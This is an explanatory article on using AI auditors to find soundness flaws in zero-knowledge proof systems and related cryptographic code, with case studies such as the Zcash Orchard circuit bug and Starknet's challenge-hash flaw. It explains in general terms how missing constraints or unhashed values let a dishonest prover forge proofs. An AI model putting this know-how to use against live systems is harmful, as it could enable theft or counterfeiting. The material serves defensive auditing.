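# How far AI auditors can be trusted to verify high-assurance cryptographic code

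## What high-assurance cryptographic code promises and how it fails

High-assurance cryptographic code is software that has to be correct because a mistake in it would go unnoticed. In most programs, a bug eventually causes a crash or a wrong answer that somebody notices. But a bug in a program that checks cryptographic proofs can make it accept a false proof, and the acceptance looks the same as any other. The category covers zero-knowledge proof systems, which let one party convince another that a computation was correct. It also covers cryptographic libraries with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and the software a computer uses to attest to what it has run.

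Specialist firms have long audited high-assurance cryptographic code by reading it. In 2026, AI auditors came into use as well. An AI auditor is a language model, together with the software that directs it, used to search code for security flaws. AI auditors have found serious flaws that experts had missed. One of these flaws, in the Orchard circuit of the cryptocurrency Zcash, was live from May 2022 until June 2026, according to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*. Whether anyone should rely on AI auditors depends on what the code is meant to guarantee and how that guarantee can fail.

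### Provers, verifiers and witnesses

A zero-knowledge proof is a short proof that someone did a computation correctly, and it need not reveal the private inputs. The prover runs the computation and produces the proof, and the verifier checks it with far less work than repeating the computation would take. A payment system can use such proofs to show that a transfer creates no new money without revealing the amounts.

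Proof systems work on equations, so a developer must first turn the program into equations. *SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for surveys of a field, describes the standard route. The developer writes constraints, which are equations that the values in a proof must satisfy, and together the constraints form the circuit. Constraints can use only addition and multiplication, so the developer has to re-encode a comparison such as "is x smaller than y?" Many systems also limit each constraint to a single multiplication of unknowns. *zkFuzz* (Takahashi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of y = x⁴, which becomes two constraints, z = x² and y = z², with z as a helper value. The values that the prover supplies to satisfy the constraints, often private ones, are called the witness. The prover proves that it knows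 a witness that satisfies every constraint.

The proof is useful because of two properties, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that even a dishonest prover cannot prove a false statement to the verifier, except with negligible probability. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Hiding the private inputs is a third property, which some systems called "zero-knowledge" lack. Completeness failures tend to draw complaints from honest users whose valid proofs are rejected, but soundness failures draw none.

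Soundness is also the property that usually fails. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey, collected 141 flaws that auditors, researchers and developers had reported between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 124 broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and 3 leaked private information. The survey acknowledges that its sample leans towards flaws that auditors are good at spotting, so the proportions are a rough guide.

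### Hand-written circuits and zkVMs

Developers build proof applications in two ways. One is to write the circuit by hand in a specialised language, of which Circom is the best known. The developer writes the same logic twice, once as instructions that calculate the witness and once as constraints that the verifier will enforce. Circom has one operator that only assigns a value to a variable and another, differing by two characters, that also adds a constraint. Circom's *Signals & Variables* documentation discourages all but experts from using the assign-only operator and calls it the most common source of buggy code.

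When the two versions of the logic differ, the circuit can be too strict, so that honest provers fail, or under-constrained, meaning that its equations also accept values the intended computation would never produce. Of the 141 flaws that Chaliasos and colleagues collected, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those were under-constraint flaws. The largest group, 34 circuit flaws, came from mistranslating ordinary logic into equations. Another 25 came from missing constraints on inputs, often because the developer of a reusable component expected its caller to add them. In 14 cases, the developer assigned a value correctly but never constrained it.

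The alternative is a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a proof that an ordinary program ran correctly. The developer writes the program in a conventional language such as Rust and compiles it to a fixed set of processor instructions. The circuit describes how the processor repeatedly fetches, decodes and executes instructions, rather than describing the application itself. The zkVM runs the program, logs every step in an execution trace, and checks the trace against constraints grouped by instruction type, such as addition or memory access. Further arguments link the groups, ensuring, for instance, that a value read from memory always equals the value last written there. Frequent and computationally intensive operations such as hashing usually get dedicated circuits.

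Application developers who use a zkVM don't write constraints, which removes one source of error. But the zkVM's builders still write many, and one missing constraint affects every application that runs on it. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs and found eleven soundness or completeness bugs in three of them. One bug, in the RISC Zero zkVM, had survived earlier audits and earned a $50,000 bounty. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports another 14 previously unknown flaws in production zkVMs, all of which the maintainers confirmed and patched.

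### A worked example: is this number zero?

A very small circuit can show what a missing constraint does. Circuits use arithmetic modulo a prime number, so numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 17, the only numbers are 0 to 16, and 3 × 6 = 18 counts as 1. Because 17 is prime, every number except 0 has an inverse, which is a number that multiplies with it to give 1. For example, the inverse of 3 is 6. Circom's default prime has 77 digits, but the same rules apply.

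The task is to output 1 if the input is zero and 0 if it is not. There is no "if" in a system of equations, so the standard circuit, which Circom's *Basic Operators* sets out, uses a helper value called inv and two constraints:

out = 1 − in·inv

in·out = 0

The honest program sets inv to the inverse of the input, or to 0 when the input is 0. For in = 3, inv is 6, so out = 1 − 18 = −17, which is 0 modulo 17. The constraint in·out = 0 also holds, since 3 × 0 = 0. The output 0 correctly indicates that 3 is not zero.

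Now suppose the developer forgot the constraint in·out = 0. The prover can then choose any value for inv, not just 6. If it chooses inv = 0, the remaining equation gives out = 1, and the verifier accepts a proof that 3 is zero. The missing constraint would have made the verifier reject this proof, because 3 × 1 is 3, not 0.

| Prover's choice of inv, for in = 3 | Resulting out | in·out | Accepted if in·out = 0 is missing | Accepted by the full circuit |
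|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | yes | no |

If a payment circuit used the broken version to check that "money in minus money out" equals zero, a dishonest prover could create money. The mistake is also easy to miss, because no variable looks unconstrained. zkSecurity's *Common Circom Pitfalls and How to Dodge Them, Part 1*, which works through the same omission with the number 42, points out that all three variables still appear in the one remaining constraint.

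The broken circuit accepts 289 witnesses, because any of the 17 inputs can be paired with any of the 17 values of inv. The honest program produces only 17 of these. The full circuit accepts 33, one for each of the 16 non-zero inputs and 17 for the input 0, where inv can be anything because in·inv is always 0.

Those 16 extra witnesses are harmless because out is 1 in all of them. Takahashi and colleagues call a circuit under-constrained if it accepts a pair of input and output that the computation would not produce, so spare freedom in the helper values does not count. The standard circuit is fine by that definition, yet they report that earlier pattern-matching tools flag it as a bug. An auditor, human or AI, therefore has to work out whether a free value can change the output, not just notice that it is free. Takahashi and colleagues prove that deciding this is NP-complete in general, so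 no known algorithm is efficient on every circuit.

### Why ordinary tests miss the flaw

The broken circuit has only 17 possible inputs, and it passes a test that tries them all. The honest program always computes the right inv, so the output is always correct and the verifier accepts each proof, exactly as with the full circuit. Leaving out a constraint has no visible effect when the witness satisfies it anyway. To expose the flaw, a test has to replace the program that computes the witness, and normal test suites run that program as written.

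Safety checks inside the honest program don't stop a malicious prover either. Circom's "assert" statement halts witness generation when a condition fails, so during development it behaves much like a constraint, but it adds no equation. As zkSecurity explains, a malicious prover can copy the code, delete the assert and run the rest. Nearly half of the real-world bugs that Takahashi and colleagues found with their tool were circuits that accept inputs on which the honest program would have aborted.

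Their tool, zkFuzz, simulates a dishonest prover. It randomly alters the witness program, runs the altered version, and looks for outputs that differ from the honest ones but still satisfy the constraints. Since random values modulo a 77-digit prime would almost never expose a bug, it concentrates on values likely to cause trouble, such as 0, 1 and numbers just below the prime. On 452 real Circom circuits it found 85 bugs, 59 of them previously unknown. Hochrainer and colleagues do something similar for zkVMs by injecting faults into runs whose correct output they know in advance. These results are good evidence that ordinary testing had missed many bugs, but weaker evidence about what remains, because this kind of search finds bugs near the places where it looks.

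### Challenges computed by hashing

Even if a circuit contains every constraint it needs, a bug in the surrounding proof system's code can make proofs forgeable. Many proof systems are first designed as an exchange between a prover and a verifier. The prover commits to some values, the verifier replies with a random number called the challenge, and the prover must give an answer consistent with both. A cheating prover fails because it had to commit before it knew the challenge.

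Exchanging messages with the verifier is impractical when the verifier is a blockchain or a person who will check the proof next year. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for this exchange. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, and the verifier recomputes the same hash. A cryptographic hash function turns data into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation, and any change to the data changes the number. The prover therefore still has to choose its messages before it learns the challenge.

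That holds only for the values that go into the hash. If the developer leaves out a value that the prover chooses and a later check uses, the challenge does not depend on that value. The prover can then compute the challenge first and pick the value afterwards to make the check pass. So every value that the prover can influence and that enters a check must go into the hash before the challenge is computed. The statement being proved also belongs in the hash, as Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov stress.

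Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) illustrates the rule with one of the simplest proofs, in which the prover shows that it knows a secret exponent behind a public number h. The hash has to cover h, the system's two public parameters and the prover's opening message. If it omits h or the opening message, a dishonest prover can forge proofs for numbers whose secret exponent it doesn't know.

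Developers have kept breaking the rule even after it was publicised. A survey by Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) found 36 faulty implementations affecting 12 proof systems. In June 2025, a researcher at the audit firm zkSecurity reported a case in a Solana program that verifies proofs about encrypted balances. According to Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025), an attacker could have minted unlimited confidential tokens or drained a victim's balance. Engineers disabled the feature the next day, and no exploit is known. In this type of proof, zkSecurity notes, the prover supplies part of the challenge, and the program did not hash that part. The omission is understandable, because a developer who assumes that challenges come from the verifier has little reason to hash one.

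Then, in March 2026, OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* described the same class of error in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. A dishonest prover could have used it to prove mathematically impossible statements, such as the existence of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers have fixed all six systems, each with a line or two of code.

OtterSec says implementers keep leaving values out of the hash partly because academic papers usually describe the interactive version of a protocol and leave the hashing to them. Modern systems also have layers, and whoever writes one layer may assume that another hashes a given value. Hashing takes time, so there is pressure to leave out whatever seems safe to omit. Tests are no more useful here than they are for circuits, because an honest prover's proof passes whether or not the value is in the hash.

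Some failures lie outside the code that auditors normally read. Groth16, a widely used proof system, needs public parameters that its operators generate in a multi-step ceremony before launch. In February 2026, zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* reported the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge applications. Both applications had skipped the last step of the ceremony, so false proofs could pass verification however good the circuits were. Friendly hackers took roughly $1.5 million from one application to keep the funds safe, and an attacker drained the other, which held far less. zkSecurity admitted that this could have happened to a project it had audited, because deployment is often outside an audit's scope.

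The count of known exploits may understate how many attacks have occurred, because a forged proof leaves little trace in a system that hides amounts and identities. Chaliasos and colleagues warn that it can be especially hard to determine whether an attack has happened.

### Formal verification and its trusted computing base

Formal verification is the most ambitious answer to these problems. Someone specifies what the code should do, builds a mathematical model of the code, and writes a proof that the model meets the specification. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Lean and Rocq are widely used systems for writing and checking such proofs.

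For the zero-test circuit, the specification could require that, whenever both constraints hold, out is 1 if in is 0 and 0 otherwise. The proof is short. If in is 0, then out = 1 − in·inv gives out = 1. If in is not 0, then in·out = 0 forces out to be 0, because modulo a prime a product is zero only when one of its factors is. The proof covers every witness a prover could supply, honest or not, and it works for the 77-digit prime as well as for 17. Without the constraint in·out = 0, the argument for non-zero inputs fails and nobody can complete the proof, so attempting it exposes a mistake that exhaustive testing could not catch.

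The guarantee still depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything assumed correct without proof. Kolozyan and colleagues describe in detail what belongs in it, and the zero-test circuit is small enough to show how each part can go wrong.

A proof checker can't detect that a theorem states the wrong thing. If the specification had required only that out is 1 whenever in is 0, the broken circuit would provably satisfy it. The checker would approve the proof, and the circuit would still accept that 3 is zero.

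The proof is about a model of the code, so we also have to trust that the model matches the code that runs. An engineer who copies the circuit into Lean by hand, and who knows the standard version, might well write down both constraints when the deployed code has only one. Teams guard against this by testing the model against the code. One team that modeled the Jolt zkVM compared its tables with the originals, checking every input for tables with at most 65,536 entries and random inputs for larger ones. These tests were careful, but they don't prove that the model matches the code.

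An extraction tool can replace the copying by reading the constraints from the real code and writing them in the proof checker's language, which keeps the model close to what runs. The tool then becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a bug in it could add or drop a constraint. So does any compiler that processes the code after the stage the proof covers. Developers can instead write the circuit inside the proof system from the start, as they do with the Clean framework. There is then no separate model that could be wrong, but developers have to rewrite their circuits.

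The last thing to trust is the proof checker, along with the axioms and any outside solvers that the proof uses. The core of a checker is usually small, and it is probably the least worrying part. Solvers pose a subtler problem, because even if the checker can confirm the certificate a solver returns, somebody still has to trust that the solver was given the right question.

Projects also sometimes assume properties that they could have proved. The proofs for the OpenVM zkVM assume the correctness of the argument that ties its groups of constraints together. For ZKsync Era, a system that settles batches of transactions on Ethereum, a proof shows that the on-chain verifier matches its specification, but nobody has verified that the specification is sound. Kolozyan and colleagues found no zkVM that was verified from end to end. Existing proofs mostly cover the constraints for individual instructions,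 while challenge hashing, witness generation and the verifiers remain largely unproven. Of the 48 developers and auditors they surveyed, over 80 percent were at least somewhat concerned about the trusted computing base. "Formally verified" therefore means little until one knows which property of which component the proof covers. Flaws have also turned up in verified libraries.

Rules for AI may come to depend on compute attestations and proofs of training. A compute attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running or has run. A proof of training is cryptographic or statistical evidence that a model came from a declared training run. A regulator who relies on either sees only that the check passed, so a hidden flaw in the checking code could let a false declaration through without giving anyone a reason to look again.

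## How an AI audit of cryptographic code works

Much of the work in an AI audit of source code is deciding which suspected flaws are real before they go into the report, because language models readily flag possible flaws. When the audit firm zkSecurity built its first AI auditor, SnarkSentinel, false alarms were by far the biggest problem, and sorting through them took more time than any other part of the research, according to the firm's *Bug Hunt*. zkSecurity has since released circom-auditor, a free tool for Circom circuits, and describes each stage of how it works in *Circom-Auditor*.

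### From source code to report

Circom-auditor is a "skill", a package of written instructions and small scripts for a coding agent, which is a language model that can open files and run commands. The instructions draw on mistakes that zkSecurity's auditors repeatedly find in their work. Models seem to need this help. While building SnarkSentinel, zkSecurity found that even the best models of the time sometimes gave wrong answers to basic questions about Circom, so it gave them most of the language's documentation. When it extended a later tool to Aleo, a newer platform, it also found that success depended less on the model than on the information it gave the model.

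The first stage is scoping. A script finds the Circom files, works out which ones include which, and collects the project's documentation. Third-party libraries count as background. The agents check that the project uses them correctly, for instance by constraining the inputs that a library component expects its caller to constrain, but they concentrate on the project's own code. This saves effort at some risk, since SnarkSentinel once found a critical flaw in just such a library, outside the scope of the audit. (The library's maintainers already knew of the flaw and have fixed it.)

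At this stage, people decide which code to submit, and they can add notes on what the protocol should guarantee and which attackers it should withstand. The tool suits projects of up to about 5,000 lines. For larger ones, zkSecurity advises auditing one part at a time. In the firm's own tests, the tool found most known bugs in isolated circuits but fewer in whole codebases. A flaw outside the chosen scope can go undetected however capable the model is. For example, zkSecurity says that a model given a very simple prompt immediately detects the skipped ceremony step behind the first two known exploits, but most audits don't cover that step.

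Next comes hunting. Circom-auditor splits the search among 17 subagents, which are separate runs of the model with separate instructions, and runs at most six at once. They all read the same code:

- Six look for known Circom mistakes, such as missing range checks (constraints that keep a number within bounds).
- Six take one class of bug each, such as arithmetic that wraps around unexpectedly, or a switch that should be 0 or 1 but could be any number.
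- Three look for numerical and other bugs that fall between those categories, including ones that appear only when a developer combines components.
- Two ignore the known mistakes. One tries to violate each circuit's unstated assumptions, and the other attacks the code however it can.

The SnarkSentinel experiments probably explain why the assignments are narrow. When the team pasted all the relevant code under a single short prompt, results were poor even if everything fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). When the team supplied only the code related to a bug it already knew about, the model sometimes found the bug. Nobody can select code that way for an unknown bug, but a developer can narrow the question instead. The people involved at this stage are the experts who wrote the 17 assignments before the audit began.

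In the judging stage, the tool merges duplicate reports and then tests, in order, whether each remaining candidate's attack works against the actual constraints, whether the bad witness is reachable, whether a malicious prover can exploit it, and whether it causes real harm. The zero-test circuit shows why one test would not be enough. A report that the helper value inv can take any value when the input is 0 would be true, but the candidate should fail because that freedom is harmless. A report that the constraint in·out = 0 is missing from a payment circuit should pass all four tests. A fresh agent then checks again whether each surviving candidate is exploitable.

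For each confirmed flaw, the report lists the root cause, a proposed fix and the subagent that found it. "Confirmed" means that the candidate survived the tests and has a concrete exploitation scenario, which is a weaker standard than a working attack. The report lists a candidate without such a scenario as a lead, so that a person can still look into it.

Keeping the leads is sensible, because models also make mistakes when they dismiss or downgrade a finding. In one case, SnarkSentinel pointed to a critical flaw that zkSecurity's auditors had already found, then classed it as unexploitable because of a statement in the project's documentation that 2048-bit numbers are too hard to factor. That statement is wrong for numbers with only small prime factors. circom-auditor could make the same mistake, since it also uses project documentation to work out what the code should do. In another case,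 SnarkSentinel rated a critical flaw as minor.

A full run typically takes well under half an hour. As zkSecurity points out, conventional circuit-checking tools produce verdicts and counterexamples that a machine can check, but a person still has to read a language model's report. The firm presents the tool as a cheap first pass that does not replace manual review, a more thorough AI audit or formal verification.

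### Why logic flaws are hard to confirm

A computer can do most of the work of confirming some kinds of bug. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as not misusing memory, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A program that reads memory it should not touch will often crash, and standard tools can detect the error when it doesn't. So if an AI auditor suspects a memory error, it can run the program on an input that should trigger the error and watch for a crash, without knowing what the program is for.

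A logic flaw breaks a rule specific to the program, which runs normally but returns a wrong answer. In testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program behaved correctly. General-purpose oracles exist for memory errors but not for logic flaws. With a soundness flaw, for example, accepting a false proof looks the same as accepting a true one.

A model can try to supply the missing oracle by inferring what the code should do and writing a test for it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done this for Python packages. For a sorting function, a test might generate many random lists and check that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before. That covers far more cases than a few hand-picked examples. But a broken function that always returned an empty list would also pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The test can only catch bugs that violate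 its rule, just as a machine-checked proof can only show that code meets its specification.

Circom developers write the logic twice, once as a program that computes the values and once as constraints that check them. A tool such as zkFuzz can therefore use the program as its oracle, which works well for finding missing constraints. But if the developer misunderstood the task and made the same mistake in both versions, the two agree and the tool cannot detect the mistake.

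### Four ways to search for logic bugs

In December 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of ways to use models on such bugs, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). The researchers tested four methods:

- In agentic code review, the model explores the code and looks for bugs, much as a human reviewer would.
- With informal correctness proofs, it tries to argue in ordinary prose that the code always obeys a rule, and a step that it cannot justify may point to a bug.
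- In fuzzing, a program runs the code on huge numbers of generated inputs while checks written by the model look for violations.
- In symbolic execution, an engine treats the inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would lead to a violation.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 logic bugs that developers had disclosed and fixed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the unpatched code. In "informed" trials it also received the rule that the bug broke, while in "blind" trials it had to work out the rule itself. Each method was run three times per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs submitted per run. A bug counted as found if at least one input made the patched and unpatched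 versions behave differently.

| Method | Bugs found, blind (of 21) | Bugs found, informed (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The two methods that rely mainly on reading and reasoning did far better than the two that rely on heavier tools. Even the 13 in the table overstates how well symbolic execution did. According to Pogorelec, the model found those bugs while reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two. The difference between 11 and 8 in the blind trials is too small to rank code review above informal proofs.

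Code review found 11 of the 21 bugs without the rule the code had to follow, and 20 when the researchers supplied it. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what the code was supposed to do, which is a good reason to give an AI auditor a clear specification and threat model. This may be easier for cryptographic code, since soundness is a well-defined goal and many protocols have a published description. But none of the bugs came from a zero-knowledge proof system, so the study is only indirect evidence about such systems.

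Anthropic's fuzzer did poorly, but zkFuzz did well on real Circom circuits, perhaps because its oracle and its choice of values both suit that target. Anthropic's fuzzer had to rely on checks that a model wrote for each program, and even a perfect check can't catch a bug that no generated input triggers.

Newer models did much better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the gain may come from memory, since the newer models have memorized some of the old bugs (Antipov, 2026, *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*). A run that missed its target could still find other bugs. Across the old versions of the projects, the models found another 316 distinct bugs. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

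The researchers also searched current software, where an AI can't find a new flaw by recalling it. One flaw in macOS let any local user take full control of the machine, and recent hardware memory protections would not have stopped it. Another flaw, in the open hardware security module Caliptra, let an attacker swap the firmware after Caliptra checked it but before Caliptra loaded it. Apple and Caliptra's developers have fixed these flaws.

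The benchmark's grader could compare the code with a patched version. In a real audit of new code, no patched version exists because the bugs haven't been found yet, so the auditor needs another way to show that a finding is real.

### When a forged proof can settle the matter

For many soundness flaws, that other way is to forge a proof. The AI auditor built by Axiom, the company behind the OpenVM zkVM, works towards this from the start. Sun (2026) explains in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* that its agents propose candidate flaws, discard the false alarms and try to confirm the rest with working demonstrations. Each agent works in its own isolated computing environment, or sandbox, with the target code and a private database of security issues from Axiom's reviews of OpenVM. The database contains both real flaws and false alarms the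 auditor has raised before. Sun considers those false alarms critical because without them the auditor would produce a flood of incorrect reports.

In June 2026, Axiom's staff ran the auditor on stwo-cairo, the proof system behind the Starknet blockchain, using a general prompt that didn't single out any component. The auditor reported that one value was missing from the challenge hash. To confirm this, it altered the prover and produced a proof of an incorrect multiplication result, which Starknet's unmodified verifiers accepted.

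If the real verifier accepts a proof of a false statement, that is strong evidence of a bug because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Anyone can rerun the verifier and check that the statement is false, for example by redoing a multiplication. The auditor can alter the prover freely, since a dishonest prover can run any software, but must leave the verifier unchanged and show independently that the statement is false. For a hand-written circuit, the auditor can sometimes skip the proof and give a witness that satisfies every constraint but produces a wrong output, which anyone can check with arithmetic alone.

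A forged proof is little help in judging a flaw's consequences. On Starknet, only an authorised prover can submit proofs, so an attacker would have needed to control that prover, and Sun reports that no user assets were at risk. People had to establish this and work out when the flaw had entered the code, which Axiom at first got wrong. People also reported the flaw to StarkWare, the company that develops the system, which deployed a fix.

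Many other flaws can't be demonstrated by proving a false statement. If a proof leaks private information, the statement is true and the verifier is right to accept it, so the auditor has to demonstrate the flaw by recovering that information. Completeness flaws are easier to confirm, because the auditor only has to show that the verifier rejects an honest prover's valid proof.

The difficult cases are circuits that correctly prove the wrong thing. Many private payment systems use a nullifier, a one-time tag that prevents anyone from spending the same coin twice. zkSecurity gives the example of a nullifier that isn't bound to the right action, so the verifier may accept a valid proof where it should not count. An agent can demonstrate this behaviour, but someone who knows the application's purpose has to say that it is wrong. A reusable component raises a similar problem, because a missing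 check inside it may be harmless if every caller performs the check.

Some forgeries are also hard to build. SnarkSentinel's agents could often write demonstrations for ordinary bugs, especially when a testing framework was in place, but they tended to get stuck when the attack involved cryptography, such as one that needed key pairs with particular properties. Axiom's result shows that a later auditor could overcome this obstacle in at least one serious case. Still, a failed attempt at a forgery is only weak evidence that the code is sound, because a forgery may be possible even if the agent couldn't build it.

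### Repeated scans

Unlike most conventional tools, AI auditors can also give different results when run twice on the same code. zkSecurity's *zkao* (2026) cites an experiment by the security researcher Sean Heelan, in which OpenAI's o3 model looked for a known vulnerability in the Linux kernel. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs and reported no bug in many of the others.

zkSecurity designed zkao, the commercial successor to SnarkSentinel, around this variability. A customer connects a code repository, and zkao scans it on a schedule or on demand. It scans again when better models become available or when zkSecurity adds patterns from its latest human audits. It also removes duplicates, so that customers don't receive the same finding after every scan, and zkSecurity's *zkao 2.0 is here* reports improvements to that part of the system. Code that nobody has touched can therefore produce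 a new finding months later.

Repeated runs help if the model can recognise the flaw. If each run had an independent 8 percent chance of finding it, ten runs would have a 57 percent chance and fifty runs a 98 percent chance. Real runs of one model are probably not independent, because they share blind spots. If the model can't recognise a flaw, no number of runs will find it, and the customer can't tell from the results whether the flaw exists. Rescans with a better model or a new pattern from a human audit might find it, so they matter more than repetition alone.

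Each run can also add false alarms, so more scanning can mean more work for people. zkSecurity scanned several open-source cryptography projects with a model and a simple prompt, then with a model that used skills maintained by the firm's experts. When these scans found real vulnerabilities in important projects, zkSecurity also ran zkao, which in most cases found the same flaws and more severe ones. In CIRCL, Cloudflare's cryptography library, the pipeline produced many candidates, and zkSecurity confirmed seven bugs among them. zkSecurity says CIRCL's developers have fixed all seven.

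zkao's website promises that every finding is worth the customer's time, but zkSecurity still recommends the service as a complement to a human audit, either before or after it. It also vets each team before enabling scans, according to zkSecurity's *Deep Research, But for Finding Bugs*. This is presumably because a list of unfixed flaws would be just as useful to a thief.

### Building the tools before the review

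Agents can also help an audit by building analysis tools rather than looking for flaws themselves. In late 2025, the developers of the Miden zkVM asked the security firm Trail of Bits to review parts of their system before its launch. Because the code wasn't finished, the auditors had six months to prepare, which they spent having AI agents build such tools. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes the work.

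The review covered Miden's core library, a set of cryptographic routines written in a low-level language the auditors had never seen. Miden is a stack machine, so each instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack of values and puts its result back there. The code therefore rarely names the values it works on, and a reader has to keep track of where each one is on the stack. Almost no tools existed to help with this.

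The agents began with a language server, a program that lets a code editor explain and navigate the code. They had a working prototype within a few days, and it eventually showed how each instruction changes the stack. The decompiler, which turns Miden's instructions into more readable pseudocode, was much harder and took over 100 AI-generated commits. Most routines don't declare how many inputs they take, and a loop can leave the stack taller or shorter after each pass, so the same value may be in a different place each time.

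A decompiler that is occasionally wrong could hide a flaw from its users, so the auditors limited theirs to a subset of the language that it could translate correctly. They used Claude to plan and write the decompiler and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to review it. After each new feature, agents decompiled randomly selected routines and compared the results with the originals. Every error became a test that all later versions had to pass.

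The agents also built a static analysis engine, which examines code without running it, and modeled the virtual machine in Lean, which led to 95 machine-checked proofs about the core library. Dahlgren reports that the tools found real security issues. In the most striking one, the code used an input from the prover without validating it. A malicious prover could have exploited this to forge signatures in Falcon, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and steal account holders' funds. The cause is much the same as in the broken zero-test circuit, where the prover could choose an unchecked helper value.

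A static analysis tool is more consistent than a model reading the code directly, because it applies the same rule to every routine it can handle and gives the same result each time. But it detects only what its builders designed it to detect. In the Miden audit, people decided which tools to build and how much of the language the decompiler should cover, and the auditors still had to review the code once the tools were ready.

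## Flaws AI auditors have found in zero-knowledge and related code

### Zcash's Orchard circuit

Zcash is a cryptocurrency whose users can hide who paid whom and how much. It keeps hidden funds in "shielded pools", the newest of which, Orchard, opened in May 2022. To spend a note (a coin in a pool), the owner publishes the note's nullifier, a one-time tag that prevents double-spending, and a zero-knowledge proof that the nullifier is correct and the amounts balance. The note itself stays hidden from the network, so the Orchard circuit has to guarantee that each note has exactly one valid nullifier.

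According to BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026), the nullifier depends on a secret key, so the circuit has to check that the prover's key matches the owner's address. The secret key helps determine a viewing key, and the address contains the product of the viewing key and a known value called the base point. If a prover uses a different secret key, the viewing key changes, the product no longer matches the address, and the proof fails.

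The product is an elliptic-curve multiplication. Adding two points on an elliptic curve gives another point on the curve, and multiplying a point by k means adding k copies of it. Because k is enormous, the circuit works through k's binary digits, doubling a running total at each step and adding or subtracting the base point depending on the digit. Each step fills one row of the circuit, and each row holds its own copy of the base point.

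In the long middle stage of this calculation, the constraints required all the copies of the base point to equal each other but not the real base point, so a dishonest prover could run the whole stage with a different point.

Ordinary multiplication modulo 17 shows why this matters. Suppose the address is 12 and the base is 3. Only the key 4 fits, since 3 × 4 = 12. But if the prover can change the base to 16, the key 5 also fits, because 16 × 5 = 80, which is 12 modulo 17. Every key except 0 fits with some base, so passing the check no longer shows that the key is the right one.

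The mistake resembles the one that Circom's documentation warns about. Halo2, the library behind the circuit, has one function that writes a value into the circuit and another that also ties it to an existing value. The developers used the first where they needed the second. Honest wallets always wrote the right base point, so the mistake never caused a failure.

OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the public security advisory, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and describes two ways to profit from it. The main one was double-spending, since a prover could give the same note a new nullifier each time. An attacker could also have stolen someone else's note after learning its contents, for instance by compromising the software wallet linked to a hardware wallet, without needing the key that the hardware wallet protects.

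Shielded Labs, which commissioned the audit, wrote in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit ZEC (Zcash's currency) within Orchard. OSV rules out unlimited inflation of the overall supply. Both accounts can be true because Zcash's accounting system, known as the turnstile, publicly counts the value that enters and leaves each pool and blocks any withdrawal that would take out more than people have put in.

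If honest users have put 100 coins into the pool and an attacker counterfeits 1,000 more inside it, the attacker can withdraw at most 100. Once those 100 are gone, the honest users still have their notes, but no value can leave the pool. The turnstile protects people who hold ZEC outside Orchard, and the loss falls on whoever tries to withdraw from Orchard last.

### What earlier audits of Orchard had covered

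BlockSec's claim that the flaw evaded over four years of professional audits by expert cryptographers is misleading about at least one of those audits. Before Orchard's launch, Electric Coin Co., which was then developing Zcash, hired NCC Group and QEDIT to review the upgrade. It announced in *NU5 security assessments complete* that neither firm had found a serious or critical issue. But NCC Group's report, *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* (Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin, 2021), lists the Orchard code as in scope "with the exception of the 'circuit' part", and doesn't list the Halo2 component with the missing constraint. NCC Group did review the specification, but the specification correctly required the check that the code failed to enforce. Anyone who read only the announcement could easily have assumed that NCC Group had checked the circuit.

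Least Authority's *AI Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* describes a seven-week project covering five Zcash repositories, including Orchard and Halo2. The security firm used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 to collect possible flaws, which its auditors checked by hand. They confirmed 47 issues, 13 of them in Orchard and Halo2, and sent their final reports on May 29, 2026. The Orchard flaw came to light that day, one day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Earlier audits of the circuit with older models, presumably including Least Authority's, had missed the flaw, according to BlockSec.

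The audits differed in scope as well as in model, so the new model may not explain all of the improvement. Least Authority spent two to three weeks collecting leads across five repositories, on topics ranging from network crashes to wallet keys, and lists a narrower scope among the improvements it would make. The successful audit concentrated on the proof system.

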